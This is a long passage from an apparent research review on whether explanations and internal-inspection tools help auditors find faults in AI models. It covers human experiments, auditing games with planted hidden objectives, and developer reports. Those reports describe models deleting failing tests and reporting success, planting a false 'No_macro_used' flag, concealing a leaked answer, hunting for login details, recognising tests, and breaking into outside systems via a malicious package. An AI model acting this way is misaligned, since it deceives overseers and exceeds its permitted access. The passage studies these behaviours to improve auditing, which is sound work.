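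### Judging one decision at a time

Front-line workers also risk following a system's advice when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. An explanation is supposed to prevent this by showing when the advice rests on bad reasons.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple formula that added up a weight for each feature. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the formula, which had either two features or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they were no more likely to follow those predictions when doing so would have helped them.

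The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average. The evidence was more mixed for a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

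The most likely cause is information overload. In the third experiment, people estimated the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a short note pointed out which flats were unusual, and the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. The fault was visible in the formula, but the participants' task was to price flats. An engineer reviewing the same formula might well have asked about the bathrooms.

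*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. They randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw no explanations.

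Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations, The Hospitalist reports. The biased model lowered it by more than 11 points, or by about 9 with explanations, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The explanations therefore recovered only about two of the points lost. Yet they showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations failed as a safeguard in this study, though they didn't make the damage worse as they had with the flats.

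Explanations may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice because the heat maps came last. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

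### Whether people read the explanation

Such failures may have a simpler cause, which is that people don't read the explanations carefully. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this, partly by accident, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The AI was right about 73% of the time. To weed out careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

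These people weren't careless in general. Accuracy among the 283 participants analyzed rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% with the AI's help, and they did about as well as people in a supervised lab. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Throughout the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them.

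A fault can stay hidden for years when its outputs look right to the person checking them. People skip the explanation in those cases, so explanations are less likely to help front-line staff catch the harm.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations made switching much more likely, with odds about 6.5 times those of people who saw no explanation. But they didn't always help people choose when to switch. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Experienced participants were more discerning, at 51% and 37%. These subgroup figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size.

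*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of ordinary people trying to understand radiology reports, provides a counterexample. When both the reader's judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation moved readers towards the right answer. An explanation can evidently make people think again, at least when they are already working hard to understand a difficult text.

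### Explanations that show unfairness

Some recent experiments have tested whether people notice that a model discriminates. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied charts that explain biased models. Participants who understood the charts better trusted the models less, apparently because they saw the bias. Participants also trusted a model less when the chart gave more explicit information. Lower trust was the correct response to these models, so the explanations helped, though the charts made the bias fairly easy to see.

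Adding extra material to an explanation can undo that success. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), online participants judged whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a discriminatory model. Some saw a basic explanation, while others also saw padding such as the model's accuracy statistics. The padding led to unjustified support for the model. A firm could easily add such statistics without meaning to mislead anyone. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations to make a faulty model look sound.

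In an experiment on parole decisions that at first seems more encouraging, participants had no real fault to find. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole. They took the profiles from the COMPAS data and rebalanced them so that criminal histories didn't differ by race or sex. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers set the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts at random, so the charts didn't reflect any actual bias.

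Daish and colleagues measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and White candidates, in either direction. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. They conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

But the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and luck can produce large gaps when there are few decisions. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the average in this study, luck alone gives an average gap of about 27 points with four candidates of each race, about 19 with eight and about 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are close to these, and the last two are slightly smaller. The researchers say a simulation before the study ruled this problem out, but these figures suggest that luck could account for the whole trend.

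The experiment's other results don't have this problem, and they show little change. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 60% of the time, they correctly identified which group the AI was treating unfairly. They rated the version with charts as the hardest to use.

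### What carries over to a firm's own staff

The finding about unsuspected shortcuts should also apply to a firm's engineers, because it depends mostly on what heat maps contain rather than who reads them. Even an experienced engineer can't see a hospital tag in a picture that doesn't have one. But engineers, unlike the participants, can choose which cases to examine, edit the inputs, retrain the model and sort thousands of maps by computer. A skilled team with a few weeks would probably find more than the ratings in these studies suggest.

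The husky result needs more careful interpretation because the students had just been asked how the classifier tells the animals apart. Few engineers with a deadline stop to ask that about a model that scores well, so the result applies best to firms that make asking it part of someone's job and give them time to do it.

It also applies mainly to faults that look obviously absurd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive-care model that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. An engineer who saw that on a list of influential inputs would notice the problem without being told to look for one. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost had no input that looked so obviously wrong.

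The results for people pricing flats or predicting student careers apply less directly to front-line staff, who know their field and have to answer for their mistakes. The clinicians are a better guide, and they also did badly, but they read written cases in a survey and each saw only three biased predictions. A doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it kept making mistakes with very old patients, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. On the other hand, staff with a queue of cases have even less reason than paid volunteers to read an explanation they agree with.

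Some cheap changes might help front-line staff more than a better explanation would. Software can flag unusual cases, which nearly removed the harm caused by showing people the formula in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Staff can also write down their own answer before they see the system's. But in the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had thought longer about their first answer were less willing to change it, and some of them were wrong.

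Afroogh and colleagues reject explanations as a basis for users' trust but accept that they are useful for debugging. The experiments mostly support this view. A firm with a limited budget would probably find more faults by paying engineers to search the model, perhaps with help from AI agents, than by showing an explanation with every decision. If the firm does show explanations, it shouldn't count the workers who see them as a check on the model.

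## Experiments with faults planted in language models

A language model can go wrong in more ways than an image classifier, because people can ask it anything and it can answer in any words. Researchers use auditing games to test whether investigators can find a fault in such a model. One team trains a fault into a model and keeps it secret. A second team, of people or AI agents, gets the model and some tools and tries to find the fault. Researchers then score each tool by its uplift, which is how much it improves the second team's success rate.

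Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorer used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of investigators found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But the investigators used other techniques besides sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't show how much internal inspection contributed. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

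### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat the same game any number of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team made four versions of the model for each behaviour by varying two training steps. They planted the behaviour with either 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed it, or 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy, so the team trained them not to admit it. They used either a mild method that showed the models better answers or a stronger one that also penalised admissions.

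The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most settings it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model in each setting, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
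|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool had fixed | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers produced while shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all forms of output testing. In each, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts and returned all the results together. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

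The five internal tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

However, the 58.0% probably overstates what output testing can do. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own bad behaviour tends to produce similar text when given raw text to continue, and the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on these models. A firm's model is unlikely to have been trained on reports about its own faults. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

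Which tool works best also depends on the behaviour. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked up concepts related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, and in 15 with each of two of the output-testing tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this behaviour. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write messages in the user's place, many of which said the user worked at Anthropic.

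### Why good evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues without improving the investigator's success rate. One reason was that the investigator often didn't use the tools it had. For example, it never tried the basic version of raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that version was available.

Tools could also distract the investigator. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and it based many of those questions on ideas from the summaries. This helped it recognise models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, and its successes rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But with a model that withholds information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Shifting a model's activations towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it didn't have,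 and the investigator followed these false leads.

The investigator sometimes received the right clue but failed to interpret it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a strong hint, a concept about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

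Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. One of those would probably use more of the clues it gets, and the success rates might be much higher. But a stronger investigator would also write better prompts for output testing, so it's hard to say which kind of tool would benefit more.

### Errors that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour that models had picked up without anyone planting it. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers and proposes possible causes. It then edits the prompt to test each cause and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.

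In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a short animation program. The program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" means rounding down. If max is 10 and min is 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said the function returned 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers.

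The investigator suspected the names, because "max" isn't the maximum here. When it renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. The model was using the names as a shortcut. Names usually indicate what a function does, but they don't affect what it returns.

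An investigation costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. A firm could therefore investigate a thousand oddities for about $1,000 to $2,000, which limits what it should pay for an internal tool that does the same job.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internals help to predict what such an edit will do. AI developers use tools of this kind to examine models before release. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Its AUC was 81.4 with the conversation alone, 81.0 with an activation oracle, 80.8 with a natural language autoencoder and 81.2 with a sparse autoencoder, so none of the tools improved its predictions. They did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 79.3 to 65.4 with the natural language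 autoencoder.

The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The text from the natural language autoencoder stated the cause in only three of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The text could also mislead, as when a model had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The decoded text was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that the model had thought of a celebrity and wrongly expected that changing the default would make no difference.

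The study didn't compare internal tools and prompt edits fairly, because it used the results of the edits to decide which answers were correct. The team also kept only behaviours with a clear cause that an edit could isolate. Internal tools may be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that internal tools often suggest causes nobody had thought of, which is the main reason some researchers value them. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of some odd behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. The models named the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But in these cases someone had already noticed the odd behaviour, which isn't true of undetected harm.

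CHIVE's screening has the same weakness, because it looks for behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of answers. A wrongful refusal from the insurer's model would look like any other refusal, so the screening would probably miss it.

### Evidence in favour of internal tools

Several studies are more favourable to internal inspection. In one of the strongest, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for bias in language models that made simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. For credit, they asked each model to classify 1,000 real applicant profiles as good or bad risks.

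The usual output test changes the applicant's stated sex and compares the answers. The internal method leaves sex out of the profile and changes the activations instead. The researchers first find a direction v in the activations that separates feminine from masculine text. They then replace each activation h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is the same direction with length 1, and ρv̂ is the gender signal already present in h. Subtracting it makes the activation neutral, and λ then sets a new signal anywhere from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the line relating λ to the predicted chance of bad credit. A model that ignores gender should score about zero.

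Changing the stated sex moved Llama 3.1 8B's predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, but the internal score was 5.1, with men rated as the worse risks. To check this, the researchers added first names to the profiles. Names given almost exclusively to one sex produced a gap of 4.3 points, so the internal method had found a real bias that the standard test had missed.

The check with names is itself a cheap output test, though. The gap also fell to 1.3 points when the researchers included all names that belong to one sex at least 90% of the time. The internal score therefore seems to describe an extreme case more than a typical applicant.

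The evidence from the criminal trials is weaker. In a model trained on legal texts, the internal method measured a racial bias of 19.7 points in convictions, compared with 2.9 in the output test. But the internal score was only 4.6 when the researchers derived the direction from a different set of texts, and the bias reversed when they stated the defendant's race outright. The method also requires someone to name the concept in advance. Like the concept test in the experiments with people, it can confirm a suspected gender bias but can't reveal bias against a group that nobody has thought of.

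In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools can find the inputs behind a decision without such a suspicion. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of these facts. An AI investigator saw ten random decisions, with or without the output of an internal tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

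It was right 75.0% of the time with no tool and 79.7% of the time with RelP, which estimates how much each fact influenced the decision. RelP helped more with identifying which facts the rule used, raising the score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Identifying these facts matters more for finding shortcuts, because a firm can question an odd input without knowing the exact rule. Sparse autoencoders and most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. They mainly picked up which facts were in the prompt, not which ones the model relied on.

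The researchers also trained some of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and others to explain them falsely. Truthful explanations raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, more than any internal tool did. False explanations lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, while RelP still helped. So internal tools are most useful when a firm can't trust the model's explanations, though the firm often won't know whether it can trust them.

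RelP had an advantage in this experiment because the investigator couldn't choose which decisions to see. A firm can query its own model as often as it likes, so it could change each fact in turn and see whether the decision changed, as an analyst could have done with the pneumonia network.

Output testing also has limits, because a model might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities (sandbagging). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human investigators looked for such models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify them. This doesn't prove that internal inspection would have been enough.

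### Letting the investigator choose the inputs

Two recent experiments gave an AI investigator unlimited choice of inputs to clinical prediction models, which are closer to the insurer's system than a chatbot is. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient, and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

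GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models three times each. It could run any computation and submit any patient record, but it saw only the models' predictions. Across the 24 models with a planted flaw, it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically within about 16 minutes. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. An ordinary program that the researchers wrote to detect these kinds of flaw found all 24.

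It also raised many other concerns, listing an average of 17 problems per run on the sound models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that the researchers could check failed their test, mostly because they described something that was in the model but very small. A firm could have a program check each report against the model before anyone reads it. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, which is a more serious limitation because the result doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do with a kind of fault they didn't name.

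A companion experiment compared output testing with access to a model's internals. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated records of patients with bleeding around the brain and removed many deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. A small neural network trained on these records underestimated the risk for that group. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs, three with access to the network's weights and three without. In six runs on a network without the planted fault, it raised one false alarm, in a run with access to the weights.

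This fault resembles the one in the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, because both models learned a misleading pattern from their records. But an unusually low predicted risk for one group doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. Someone still has to check whether these women really die less often or the records are incomplete.

The network also had only 209 weights, while a language model has billions. A few thousand queries can cover almost everything a network that small might do. Nobody can test a chatbot that thoroughly, so tools that examine its internals could help more.

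### What a planted fault can and can't show

Experiments with planted faults can measure the rate of false alarms as well as the detection rate, if the researchers include models without faults. AuditBench included none. All 56 of its models had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator had ten guesses each time. A firm whose model had no fault would also receive ten guesses, and might spend weeks ruling them out.

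The bigger problem is that a planted fault may not look like a natural one inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

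The quirks were still much easier to find when the researchers had trained them directly into a model. In those models, activation oracles led an AI investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 16.3% when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers, and 10.8% when the researchers had mixed it into one stage of the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. That last method is probably the closest to how a real fault arises, so most auditing games may make internal tools look better than they are.

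Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. A model with a planted fault often has something in its activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural error is often already in the prompt, like the parameter names in the animation program, so it doesn't stand out.

Planted faults may also make output testing look more effective than it is. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical language models with planted biases. Output testing succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The insurer's model only accepts or refuses claims, so it would never put its bias into words.

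The experiments by Szablewski and colleagues also show why internal tools could still be valuable. The activation oracles worked on prompts unrelated to the quirk, while an AI investigator that read the models' ordinary answers found almost nothing in most cases. An internal tool might therefore reveal a fault before anyone thinks of the question that triggers it. The tools generally worked better when the researchers could compare the model with its version from before the quirk was added. A firm that adapts an open model has that earlier version, but a firm that rents a closed model doesn't.

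## What AI developers report finding by internal inspection

The companies that build large language models can study faults nobody planted, in models people use, with full access to the activations. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the long test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe internal inspection at length. These accounts are first-hand and recent, but like the case reports on older models, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, and the company that chooses the cases also sells the models.

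### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a fault in how the model reported calculations. An automated audit, in which an AI agent holds thousands of test conversations, found the fault. In one conversation, a software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

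That could have been a deliberate lie, and a first look inside the model seemed to support this. Some of the sparse autoencoder's entries, which Anthropic calls features, represent deception and software bugs, and these were active. The team then built an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which others and finally to the output. It showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool. Both 491 and the tool's result then influenced the answer, but 491 had the stronger effect. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't set out to deceive, although features for deception became active just after it wrote the number.

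The audit found this fault from the model's outputs, and internal inspection corrected the diagnosis. The correction is useful because lying and mixing up two numbers need different repairs. But an output test might also have separated the two explanations. On a problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool, it would have no earlier answer to copy, so if it was only mixing up numbers, it should report what the tool returned. The company released Opus 4.6 after concluding that none of the increases in bad behaviour it had found affected the release decision.

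In another case, the fault was in the training data. The model calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 cm² but kept writing 48, and at one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong. An attribution graph traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was active while the model was still reading the question, which supports the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. However, the model's written reasoning had already shown the problem, and checking the answer key would have confirmed it.

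Early versions of the model also sometimes replied to English messages in another language. One message began with the writer's mother asleep in the next room while the writer drank vodka, and the model answered in Russian. An activation oracle's output mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the message referred to vodka. The team found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language.

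This case is the closest of the three to undetected harm, because the model inferred something about a person from very little evidence, well before the inference affected its reply. If the insurer's model inferred a claimant's nationality from their phrasing and applied a stricter standard to the claim, its decision would not reveal the inference. But the team examined these conversations because the model had already switched languages, so they knew which inference to look for.

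### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Inspection played a larger part in detecting problems with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which followed in April. The team listed worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and identified the features that represented them. It then sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these features reached a level seen in only 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was reading or writing fiction about the concept. Researchers then reviewed the most concerning groups.

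In one flagged transcript, the task involved deleting files, but a bug in the exercise had left the model without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, so a check of the result alone would probably have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in other situations. In other flagged transcripts, the model searched for the files that set out how its work would be graded, or got around limits on which tools it could use.

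The company says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found. But it reports no comparison with a plain search of the same transcripts. In all three examples, the behaviour was visible in the commands the model typed, and an AI agent reading those commands might have noticed it for less money. A threshold set at the top 1% will also flag some transcripts whether or not anything is wrong.

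Sometimes odd behaviour is easy to see but hard to explain. In one exercise, the instructions prohibited macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The line had no function, and a programmer could have spotted that it was false. The model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in plain English much as an activation oracle does, described the line as a trick to get past automatic checks. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

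Inspection can also produce evidence in a model's favour. In another task, the model was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer, but it wrote too broad a search and the answer came back anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating became active, and the model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight", as it wrote in its reasoning. That reasoning alone revealed the cover-up, so inspection mainly helped explain how the episode began. This happened in an early version of the model, and the company hasn't seen such cover-ups in the final one.

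The tools sometimes give different results. In one exercise, the model's repair to a program broke a test that had been passing, so the model deleted the test and reported success. The verbaliser's output showed signs that the model was reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of the words, while the sparse autoencoder's showed none. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. That may be right, but a team that always trusts the result that points to a problem will rarely clear a model of suspicion.

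Even an accurate label can mislead. One early version of the model, asked to save some code to a shared store, searched the computer's memory for login details it didn't have. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model stopped searching and tried ordinary methods. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, because it refused the task as unsafe. The feature seems to represent both the risky idea and the objection to it, so a firm that sees it active can't tell from that alone whether its model is about to do something dangerous or refuse.

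The researchers also tried to find out why some reckless behaviour had become more common during training, but they struggled to trace the change to particular features. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which any firm that keeps its training data can do at almost no cost.

The company offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, largely because tests had shown how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws, not because of what internal inspection had found.

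### Whether a model recognises a test

A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test, and its outputs are a poor guide to whether this is happening. Anthropic therefore applied the verbaliser just before each of Mythos Preview's replies in its automated audits. It found signs that the model had recognised a test in 7.6% of these turns, usually without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were unclear. The same method found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real programming work inside the company. This makes the 7.6% figure more believable, since a tool prone to false positives would have flagged more of the real work too.

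An earlier measurement, on Opus 4.6, is harder to interpret. The team sampled 50 random points from each transcript of a blackmail test and counted the model as aware of being tested if the oracle's output mentioned a test at any of them. Anthropic reports very high rates of awareness. But if the oracle's output wrongly mentioned a test 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, about 64% of transcripts would meet this criterion by chance.

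The researchers also weakened the internal signals for recognising a test in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated the audits. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by helping with harmful requests, though still less often than the two previous models did without the change. The ordinary audits may therefore make the model look slightly better than it is. Another possibility is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, which is an explanation Anthropic gives for a similar result with Opus 4.6. In that case, weakening the suspicion would also weaken a safeguard that works in real use.

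The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found something similar when it tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days without looking inside it. The model mentioned a test in 2.3% of interactions, but when the testers asked it to judge a single interaction, it recognised a test 45.5% of the time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, mentioned tests more often (11.0%) but recognised them less often (12.5%). A model that mentions tests less may therefore be better at recognising them, so counting only the mentions could mislead a firm.

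The institute found no sabotage of safety research but warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give any formal assessment because the model mentioned tests so often in Apollo's scenarios. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the card, Apollo said the testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

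In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside computers installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's live database.

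Internal inspection didn't find any of the incidents. The company found the first three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which was discovered in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for web addresses and similar signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

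The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The card with the attribution graphs and activation oracles came out the following month, about half a year before Anthropic learned of the break-in. The tools couldn't have helped, because nobody had thought to look at that transcript. More generally, a firm that inspects a model learns about the situations it has chosen to inspect. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tested an exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within the rules.

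Also in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 lists internal inspection among the evidence for that rating, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing, but describes the inspection of recent models as limited. The rating concerns sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, so the January break-in doesn't refute it. The model was trying to finish its exercise, and had tried eight times to give up. But the break-in shows how much a firm can miss while examining a model closely.

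The researchers used internal inspection afterwards to study why the models had acted as they did. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. In July the company largely accepted this description and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and most of the evidence for this came from output tests. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it mention possible harm more often but didn't make it stop. It gave up that line of attack only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

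The internal evidence was weaker. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation at 234 steps. At 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the tool produces such text when the surroundings really are simulated. The tool's output also described some of the model's later answers as rationalisations, but Anthropic concedes that it may only have been describing the argument that the model was openly making. The researchers say they trust the written reasoning and the model's answers to questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them.

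The main changes that followed also came from studying behaviour. The company added tests modelled on the incidents and expanded its use of training exercises in which the model gets an impossible task and is rewarded for accepting failure. It had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the model much more usable without them, and now considers that a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5.

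METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This is far more access than readers of a system card get, and it should make it easier to tell whether the published examples are typical.

### How training can spoil the evidence

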